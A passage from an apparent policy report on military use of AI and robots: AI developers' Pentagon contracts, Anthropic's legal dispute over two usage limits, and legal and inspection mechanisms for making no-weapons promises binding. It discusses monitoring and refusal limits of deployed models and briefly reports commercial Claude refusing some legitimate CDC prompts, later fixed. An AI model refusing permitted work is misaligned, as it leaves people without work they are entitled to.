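Another safeguard is a hosted model's ability to refuse requests, but customers can negotiate over these refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found a contract document that described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that it was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the wording. Even if OpenAI did reject it, the Pentagon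 wanted a model that would seldom refuse its requests. Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its own settings on request.

### Atlas with Google's software

In January 2026 Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind announced that they would pair Gemini Robotics, Google's models for controlling robots, with the electric version of Atlas, the robot that DARPA paid for. Google once owned Boston Dynamics, but they are now separate companies with different rules about weapons.

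Boston Dynamics has pledged not to weaponise its robots, including Atlas, or to partner with anyone who wants to. The sales terms it has published for Spot don't cover Atlas. Google's principles no longer mention weapons. The company says its terms of use still prohibit illegal use, among other things, but an army that arms a robot may be acting legally. Someone who mounted a gun on an Atlas would therefore break Boston Dynamics' rules but possibly none of Google's public ones. The agreement between the two companies could be stricter, but its terms don't seem to be public.

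Before February 2025, both companies would have had to object. Google's old pledge might well have covered an armed Atlas under the word "implementation", even though injuring people is not the robot's main purpose.

For now, Boston Dynamics' stricter rule governs how Atlas is used, as long as customers need the company for the robot, repairs and updates. The rule does not restrict Google's model. An army that Boston Dynamics turned away could buy a robot from a company like Foundation, which wants to arm its humanoids, and ask Google for the software. It is unclear whether Google's agreement with the Pentagon covers its robotics models, but the phrase "any lawful government purpose" is broad enough to include them.

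Google might also be better placed than Boston Dynamics to notice an armed Atlas. Spot sends Boston Dynamics no images unless its owner chooses to share them, whereas a robot that relied on a model on Google's servers would have to send Google much of its camera footage, perhaps including images of a mounted gun. But since 2025 Google has also offered a version of Gemini Robotics that runs on the robot itself. If Atlas's owners use a version like that offline, Google will know as little about what they do with the robot as Meta knew about ChatBIT.

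### Should democracies have these models?

OpenAI and Google both defend their military work by arguing that democracies need capable AI to protect themselves. OpenAI, which makes the argument most fully, says democratic governments face adversaries that will use AI without similar commitments to rights or the rule of law, so withholding the technology from democracies would shift the balance of power towards authoritarian states. It adds that elected institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI.

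The last point is strong, and some critics of the companies partly agree with it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to decide matters such as targeting and its safeguards, which are a state's responsibility. A company that refuses all military work also makes a decision about national defence that nobody elected it to make.

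The argument is stronger for some uses than for others. Google's 2018 pledge already allowed work on cybersecurity and search and rescue, so Google could have helped democracies with those without changing it. To justify dropping the weapons clause, Google would have to show that democracies need its models for weapons, and it did not try to do so in its blog post. The argument is also weak for Llama, because Meta gave the American and Chinese armies the same model by publishing the weights.

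Critics have practical objections too. In 2024 Khlaaf warned that language models' errors and biases would make military operations less precise and kill more civilians. OpenAI now says that AI may help people act more precisely. Either could be right, depending on the task and how carefully people check the results, but the public has almost no data to judge by. Liguori objects to Google's contracts because she believes the technology makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war, which could be true even if the models never made mistakes.

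The most awkward reply for the companies is that elected representatives can't see what the companies have agreed to. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, for classified networks. In a letter to the defence secretary that July, Warren (2026) complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use". She also pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons.

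OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. That is consistent with its argument, but it signed its contracts first. Until Congress passes such a law, a limit of "lawful use" largely lets the Pentagon, its customer, decide on autonomous weapons.

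## Anthropic's contract limits and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic insisted on two limits to the Pentagon's use of its Claude models, refusing to allow all lawful uses. Within a week, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had formally declared the company's products a risk to national security.

Anthropic is the first company in this report that had to defend its limits against a government customer that openly objected to them. The lawsuits that followed revealed an unusual amount about a military AI contract. Much of this information is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute.

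### Two limits in a permissive contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. It had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving the company a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

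By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

The two limits were much weaker than a no-weapons promise. Neither would stop an officer from using Claude to plan an air strike that a person had ordered, or to break into an enemy's network. The limits are also imprecise, since people can reasonably disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, or how much a human must do before a weapon stops being autonomous.

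Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

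The first reason is a manufacturer's warning about its product. The second is mostly a political judgement about the law, because a more capable Claude would make mass surveillance more worrying. Anthropic tended to mix the two. Amodei assured Michael that the company was not "second-guessing" the department's expertise, but Anthropic also maintained that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

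### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memo requiring "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services.

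Michael made a more specific complaint. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible by allowing exceptions, but an officer would understandably not want to call a software company in the middle of an operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.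 Lin later pointed out that this second threat implied the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating it a supply-chain risk.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation |
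| 3 March | Hegseth signs designations under two different laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Lin suspends Trump's order and one of the designations |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
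| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Trump posted his order more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth declared in his post that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under that ban, a firm that supplied boots to the Army would have had to stop using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed such a ban.

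On 2 March Michael wrote a memo that described Anthropic as "hostile" and an unacceptable threat, but negotiations continued. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

The government typically reserves the supply-chain risk label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

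Lin ruled on the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that Congress had aimed it at covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier a saboteur. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence included Hegseth's post, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's friendly email. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

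The other law, from 2018, has a broader definition, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three judges held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the customer wants. The test, they wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the law required deception and that Congress had not meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

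The two courts could disagree about the designations without contradicting each other, because they were applying different laws. On free speech, however, they drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. This finding has some support, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any government work. But its terms had also included the two limits all that time, and the Pentagon had still given it a security clearance. Then, in early 2026, the Pentagon insisted on removing the limits and the argument became public, so the timing alone doesn't show which of these led to the designation.

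As of December 2026, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do on them. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, but does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. In its October petition, the company argued that the appeals court had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court does not seem to have announced a decision yet.

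### What Anthropic could see and stop

Anthropic could forbid the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous warfare, but it had no way to detect such use. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring program in Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the program could not block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

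In principle, a developer can also train a model to refuse. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. But Anthropic did not rely on refusals by Claude Gov to enforce the two limits, and Lin found that it could not enforce them technologically. Training would be unreliable anyway, because a model, like a classifier, often can't tell from a request how the answer will be used.

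Anthropic's only remaining power was to withdraw service, and that power was limited. The company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It also could not update the model unnoticed, because a new version of Claude replaces the old one entirely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before they approve it. Anthropic could only decline to supply the next model. That would matter a good deal over time because AI models improve quickly. The appeals court made this point against the company, writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

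Anthropic had few ways to check how the Pentagon used Claude except to ask, and one such question became one of the grounds for the designation. According to media reports that Anthropic put before the appeals court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about Claude's role in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The public evidence does not show whether the Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's performance, the law or something else. Michael nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working.

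To show in its legal case that it was no threat, Anthropic had to prove that it could not interfere with a deployed model. Its evidence was convincing enough that the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation, and said it was really worried that the company might tamper with a future version. But the same evidence means that the Pentagon could have broken both limits without Anthropic noticing. There is no public evidence that it did.

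### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The table compares the two companies' terms, using the contract language OpenAI published.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
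| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law (wording added days later) |
| What the developer can observe | Nothing directly | Requests and answers, through its own classifiers and security-cleared staff, by its own account |
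| What it can do about a breach | Decline to supply the next model | End the contract, by its own account |

Anthropic's limits would have applied even to lawful uses, whereas OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on rules that the government writes. Since Directive 3000.09 is fairly permissive, a clause that applies only where policy requires human control may forbid little. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, which would prevent the Pentagon from loosening the limits by rewriting the directive. That protection is real, but it doesn't address Amodei's objection that the existing law on surveillance was already inadequate.

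If OpenAI's account of its contract is right, it is better placed than Anthropic to enforce its limits, because it can see at least some of what the Pentagon asks its models to do. But it has already agreed to most of the uses it might see. Amodei harshly criticized the arrangement in a staff memo that The Information published, calling its safety layer "safety theater". He had a competitive interest in criticizing it, since his company had lost a customer to OpenAI that day. The public can't check who was right because the government has redacted the contract's section on oversight.

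The comparison also weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that a supplier might disable or alter a model during a war. OpenAI says it runs the models and their safeguards itself, so it could therefore do that more easily than Anthropic ever could. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the appeals hearing in May, but that is true of every supplier's models. The department's willingness to sign with OpenAI suggests that it objected mainly to Anthropic's terms, or to Anthropic itself, and less to the technical risk.

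Other suppliers, including Google, accepted similar or looser terms. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks, and Anthropic was not among them.

### Who should decide what the military may do

Defending the government's position, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who permits something they find abhorrent, but they can't remove Amodei. Thayer (2026) raises a practical concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but worries about the uncertainty for soldiers when a supplier of something they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of it. If every supplier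 did this, a commander might have to remember that one model won't help with a blockade and another won't work on anything nuclear.

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote in his refusal that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that Anthropic did not have to provide a product for purposes it considered unsafe or wrong. Free-speech and civil-liberties groups argued more broadly in a court brief (FIRE, 2026) that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about its model's safeguards.

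The two sides disagree less about principle than about what a contract limit is. It resembles declining a sale, because the customer knows the terms in advance and can buy elsewhere. But once the military has built its systems around a model, a limit can work more like a veto, because changing suppliers takes months; the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The appeals court's majority also thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer "a clean break" to examining every contractor's use of the model.

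That argument supports the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude, which nobody contested, and perhaps its right to keep Claude out of contractors' military work. It does not support cutting Anthropic off from customers whose business is unrelated to the military. Henderson warned that the next supplier would also have to accept the secretary's demands or be labelled a threat.

Anthropic's two limits should also be judged separately. A manufacturer is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and few would want an aircraft maker to keep quiet about a similar doubt. The government's argument is stronger on surveillance, because legislators should decide how far the state may watch its citizens. But Congress has not passed a law on AI surveillance of this kind, and in practice "lawful" often means what the executive's own lawyers think is lawful.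 For example, when a treaty stood in the way of arming the Predator drone, a Pentagon committee interpreted the treaty.

### What the refusal cost

In 2013 DARPA volunteered that it was not interested in designing weapons, and it gave up nothing by saying so. The Pentagon issued a very similar disclaimer during this dispute. On 26 February its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But the department would not accept Anthropic's two clauses in a contract.

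The department may have had reasons to refuse Anthropic's clauses other than wanting to do what they prohibited. If it had accepted them, other suppliers might have asked for their own, and officers would have had to guess what a company meant by "mass". But the department's assurance that it did not intend to do these things does not deserve much weight, because it declined to put that assurance in the contract.

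Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal. The company told Lin that if the government's measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement, so most of the expected loss came from the government's measures, not from losing the Pentagon as a customer. Hegseth had spelled out the threat two days before Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew broadly what it was risking.

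Anthropic prepared these estimates to persuade a judge, although the government submitted nothing to rebut them. Lin's injunction in March prevented much of the damage. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. The company still warns investors about the dispute in its prospectus for selling shares to the public, which lists the Pentagon among its risks (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026) and mentions possible lost revenue and harm to its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

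The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it had written. DARPA's statement was much weaker evidence of DARPA's intentions. The refusal doesn't show how the Pentagon had used Claude, because Anthropic couldn't see that. It also didn't keep AI out of the uses that Anthropic objected to. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to its statement in Fortune (2026), and it could give that work to suppliers with looser terms.

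## What could make a no-weapons promise binding

Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, but the company had no way to find out whether the Pentagon kept to them. The law can impose consequences for breaking a promise, but only if someone notices the breach. Inspection and technical limits can reveal a breach or make one harder, though neither helps much unless the parties agree on what the promise meant.

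### When a state's public statement binds it

A public statement alone can bind a government under international law. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and stayed away from the hearings. But in 1974 French leaders announced that the atmospheric tests were ending, first in a communiqué from the president's office in June, then at a press conference by President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing in July, and again in the foreign minister's speech to the UN General Assembly in September.

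In December 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although France had signed no agreement to do so. *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) says that public declarations "may have the effect of creating legal obligations". Such a promise, spoken or written, is binding if the state intended to be bound, even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in return. The judgment also says that courts should read these promises narrowly, because they limit a state's freedom.

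Since France now had a duty to stop, the court decided by nine votes to six that the case no longer had a purpose. It never ruled on whether the tests were illegal. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgments, suggests this was because a nuclear power might well have ignored a ruling against it.

France kept its promise as worded and moved its tests underground. When France resumed underground testing in 1995 after a three-year pause, New Zealand tried to reopen the case. The court refused because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests. So even a legally binding promise covers only the act it rules out. France's promise was also easy to check, since fallout from an atmospheric test drifts across borders.

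A chamber of the same court was more cautious in the *Frontier Dispute* judgment of 1986, between Burkina Faso and Mali. In 1975 Mali's president, Moussa Traoré, had told a news agency that his government would accept an African mediation commission's decision even if it drew the frontier through Mali's own capital. The chamber rejected Burkina Faso's argument that this remark bound Mali. It held that judges must consider all the circumstances and be especially careful with a statement addressed to nobody in particular. France could hardly have reassured the whole world except by public statements, but Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an agreement with each other and had not.

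DARPA's 2013 remark about Atlas would be very unlikely to pass this test. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries by virtue of their office, and the ICJ has accepted that other ministers sometimes can within their own field. An official at a research agency ranks far below a minister. A court that reads promises narrowly would also be unlikely to find a commitment in a journalist's paraphrase of a remark that promised nothing. DARPA was also speaking to reporters, not to another government.

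A president's formal declaration at the UN that American forces will never arm humanoids might well be binding, but it would be hard to enforce. Only another state could bring a case, and because the United States withdrew from the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, the court could hear it only if Washington consented or a treaty gave the court authority. Companies can't bind themselves this way, because the rule applies to states.

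### Consumer law and contracts

American companies that make public promises also face a risk from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In 2012 it finalised a settlement with Facebook over claims that the company had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. Many of Facebook's promises to users were voluntary, but the FTC could still act when the company's conduct contradicted them.

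The same reasoning would apply to a robot maker that advertised a no-weapons pledge while secretly arming its robots. It works less well for the cases that have occurred. A factory that buys an inspection robot may not care about the pledge, and the FTC would then struggle to show that the pledge mattered to buyers. A company that sincerely makes a promise and later withdraws it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. Google deleted its weapons pledge 14 months before it signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon, so a customer who read its principles in 2026 would not have found a false promise.

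It is also unclear whether an open letter counts as advertising. In the 1990s Nike answered critics of its suppliers' factories with press statements and letters, and a Californian, Marc Kasky, sued, alleging that Nike's statements were false. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected them as part of a political debate. California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in 2002 that a company's factual claims about its own operations could be commercial speech, which has less protection. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then dismissed it without a ruling on that question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. The robot makers' 2022 letter has elements of both commercial and political speech, because the signers described their own conduct and also asked lawmakers to act.

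Strict enforcement will lead companies to make vaguer promises, or none, if lawyers can sue over clear promises but not vague ones. Ghost Robotics never signed the letter, so it can't be sued for breaking it.

Contract law is more predictable, but a contract binds only its parties. A public pledge usually isn't a contract, because nobody has given anything in return for it. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a promise to someone who reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. An engineer who turned down another job because of Google's 2018 pledge might sue on this basis, but would have to prove that it was reasonable to rely on the pledge even though Google had warned that it might change its approach.

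The usual remedy for breaking a contract, such as Boston Dynamics' sales terms for Spot, is money. If someone mounts a rifle on the robot, though, the seller mostly loses reputation, which is hard to value in dollars. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but American courts generally enforce it only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, so a clause demanding $10 million for arming one robot dog might fail as a penalty. A seller can also require each buyer to impose the same terms on the next one, but that chain breaks the first time an owner sells the robot without them.

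### Holding the US government to its word

None of this applies to DARPA, because the FTC's power covers companies and individuals, not federal agencies. People can sue the government only where Congress has allowed it. Congress has allowed suits over actual contracts, but courts have not read that permission to include promissory estoppel.

*Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill*, a 1947 Supreme Court case, shows how strict American courts are about informal assurances. Idaho farmers asked the government's local agents whether they could insure spring wheat sown on land where winter wheat had failed. The agents said yes, but a regulation excluded such wheat from coverage. After drought destroyed the crop, the court ruled 5–4 that the government did not have to pay. A laboratory that entered DARPA's contest because of a sentence in a newspaper would have a much weaker case than the farmers,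 who had received a direct answer to their question and lost a harvest.

This seems harsh, but if any official could commit the government by talking, a careless remark to a reporter could override a law that Congress had passed. An agency that wants to bind itself can sign a contract. DARPA could have added a clause to its agreement with Boston Dynamics forbidding either of them to arm Atlas. But the two could later have agreed to delete the clause, and outsiders would probably have had no right to object.

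### The Massachusetts ban on armed robots

A statute can bind people who never made a promise, including the customers and resellers who largely cause the problem. Mintz says the Massachusetts bill on armed robots has advanced further than any other such bill in the United States. It would punish a first offence with at least 18 months in prison, and a fourth with up to 15 years.

The definitions settle some questions that the robot makers' open letter left unanswered. The text from the Massachusetts House of Representatives defines a weapon as a device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person" and a robotic device as any machine that moves or flies at a distance from its operator. The ban would therefore not cover a Spot that films targets for riflemen. The seller of a robot dog with a flamethrower could argue that the flamethrower was designed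 to clear brush. The bill covers devices, so it would not apply to an AI model that picks targets for someone else's aircraft.

Only someone who acts "knowingly" commits the offence, so Unitree could keep selling unarmed robots in Massachusetts even if some buyers later armed them. Those buyers would risk prison, a penalty that no pledge by Unitree could impose.

The bill also creates a separate offence of using any robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them. This addresses the critics' worries about ICE more directly than a weapons ban does. ICE isn't on the bill's list of exempt bodies, but federal officers can often claim immunity from state prosecution for acts within their duties.

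Boston Dynamics supported the original bill, which would make it harder for the company to abandon its pledge in its home state. But the bill's exemption for defence contractors would cover any armed robots the company built under a Pentagon contract. The attorney general could also grant waivers for education, entertainment or testing ways to prevent weaponisation, so an art collective that wanted to repeat the paintball stunt could apply for one.

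The bill provides for very little monitoring. Police would have to file quarterly reports on each use of an armed robot, including its target and whether they had a warrant, and the state would publish the reports once a year. Nobody would inspect private owners. Supporters point to a teenager who planned to attack a pride parade in Phoenix with a drone carrying explosives, a case mentioned in the Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). A ban on possession would let police make an arrest before an attack, though a robotics law won't deter someone prepared to commit murder.

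The House passed the bill in May. On 23 July the Senate attached a similar ban to a large economic development package, according to *Economic Development Bill* (2026), a post on state senator Will Brownsberger's website. The House had passed a different package, so a conference committee had to negotiate a common text, according to another state senator, Comerford.

In 2024 the Senate put a similar ban into that year's package, but negotiators dropped it from the final deal, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026). As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record that the new ban has become law.

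Americans have almost no laws protecting them from police with armed robots on the ground, but some laws restrict armed drones. Since 2018 federal law has prohibited people from flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the aviation regulator, with fines of up to $25,000, and a few states have their own bans. Guariglia (2026) was therefore too sweeping about drones when he wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation on 30 November, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that Americans have no laws protecting them from police with armed drones and robots.

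### The decision in Geneva

Massachusetts would exempt armies, but international talks in Geneva cover their use of autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on these weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

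Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed immediate negotiations on binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

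The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. I think the Red Cross has the better case, because the countries that resisted a binding text this year can resist it again in 2028. Still, a mandate to draft something is more than the talks had produced in over a decade.

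A strong treaty would also not cover most of the armed robots described so far, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A person fired the US Marines' rocket from the Unitree robot, for example. A soldier who steers a robot dog armed with a rifle makes the same decisions as one who carries the rifle. The convention has no inspectors either, so other states would have to take an army's word that a person had chosen each target.

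### A reactor for peaceful purposes

India's CIRUS reactor is a classic case of a peaceful-use promise that nobody had the right to check. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with the research reactor, to be built near Bombay, and the United States agreed to provide the heavy water it needed. India promised both countries that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes. Neither supplier obtained a right to inspect the reactor itself, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects such sites, did not yet exist.

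The CIRUS reactor started up in 1960. Its spent fuel contained plutonium, which India learned to separate at a plant it built nearby. On 18 May 1974, India used that plutonium in its first nuclear test, under the desert in Rajasthan.

India maintained that it had kept its promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". This claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for excavation and mining. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful, but she did not accept that interpretation. Canada therefore knew for three years before the test that the two governments disagreed about what "peaceful" meant in their agreement. It suspended nuclear cooperation after the test, but by then India had its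 plutonium and the knowledge to make more.

Inspectors could have measured how much fuel went into the reactor and how much plutonium came out, but that would not have settled what "peaceful" meant. The controls that followed addressed both the lack of inspection and the unclear wording. Supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to rule out any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, and to accept IAEA inspection of what they bought. From 1992 the group generally required inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities.

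Even these rules depended on the suppliers' willingness to keep applying them. In 2008 the group exempted India from the 1992 rule after the United States pressed for nuclear trade with India. India shut down CIRUS in 2010 without ever opening it to international inspectors.

### Why robots and software are harder to inspect

Inspection works fairly well for reactors because they are large, they stay in one place, and inspectors can count their fuel, seal its containers and film the storage ponds. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue more generally that whether such arrangements are possible depends on how dual use affects the information the parties have to gather and reveal, not on dual use in itself.

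They sort technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, inspectors need to get very close to detect cheating. The second is integration, meaning how thoroughly a technology is built into the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more integrated it is, the more inspectors learn about unrelated things. Agreement is hardest when a technology is both difficult to distinguish and highly integrated, because inspections close enough to detect cheating also reveal a great deal of unrelated information.

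The table applies these ideas to a reactor, a robot and an AI model. The ratings are rough judgements, not Vaynman and Volpe's own scores.

| | Research reactor | General-purpose robot | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a breach | Missing fuel or separated plutonium | A weapon, or fittings for one | Requests that serve a military purpose |
| Can an inspector recognise it? | Usually, with regular access | Easily while the weapon is attached, but hardly at all afterwards | Often not, because the same request can have a civilian purpose |
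| What else would the inspector see? | Mostly the nuclear programme | The factory, police operation or army unit that uses the robot | Customers' data, trade secrets or military plans |
| Where would the inspector have to look? | One known site | Wherever thousands of owners keep their robots | Any computer that can run a copy |

Robots are harder to inspect than reactors, mainly because an owner can remove the evidence. If inspectors give a day's notice, a soldier can take the rifle off a robot dog, leaving an ordinary inspection robot. Surprise visits would help, but few armies would accept them.

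An inspector could at least read a developer's records of an AI model it hosts, but could not find every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

### What passing an inspection is worth

An imperfect inspection can still add much more than a free statement. In the earlier invented example, a listener who heard a funder's disclaimer ended up 54% confident that the funder was peaceful. Suppose now that every peaceful funder complies with its promise and every other funder secretly breaks it. An inspector catches 70% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliers. The chance that a funder who passes is a complier is

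0.54 × 0.95 / (0.54 × 0.95 + 0.46 × 0.30) ≈ 0.79.

The disclaimer raised the listener's confidence by four percentage points, and passing the inspection raises it by another 25. A funder who fails is probably violating the promise, since only about 8% of the funders the inspector flags would be complying.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If the rifle is easy to hide and the inspector catches only 20% of violators, a pass raises confidence from 54% to just 58%. A second inspection as good as the first would raise the 79% to about 92% if the two were independent, but a violator who fooled one team would probably fool the next in the same way.

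Nobody knows such rates for robots. A friendly team could estimate them by hiding dummy weapons and counting how many the inspectors found.

### The objection about secrets

A common objection to inspection is that it exposes military and trade secrets. Even parties that keep their promises have reason to raise it. An army that let foreigners examine its robots would reveal where and how it uses them, and an AI developer that opened its computers to inspectors might lose years of work to a competitor.

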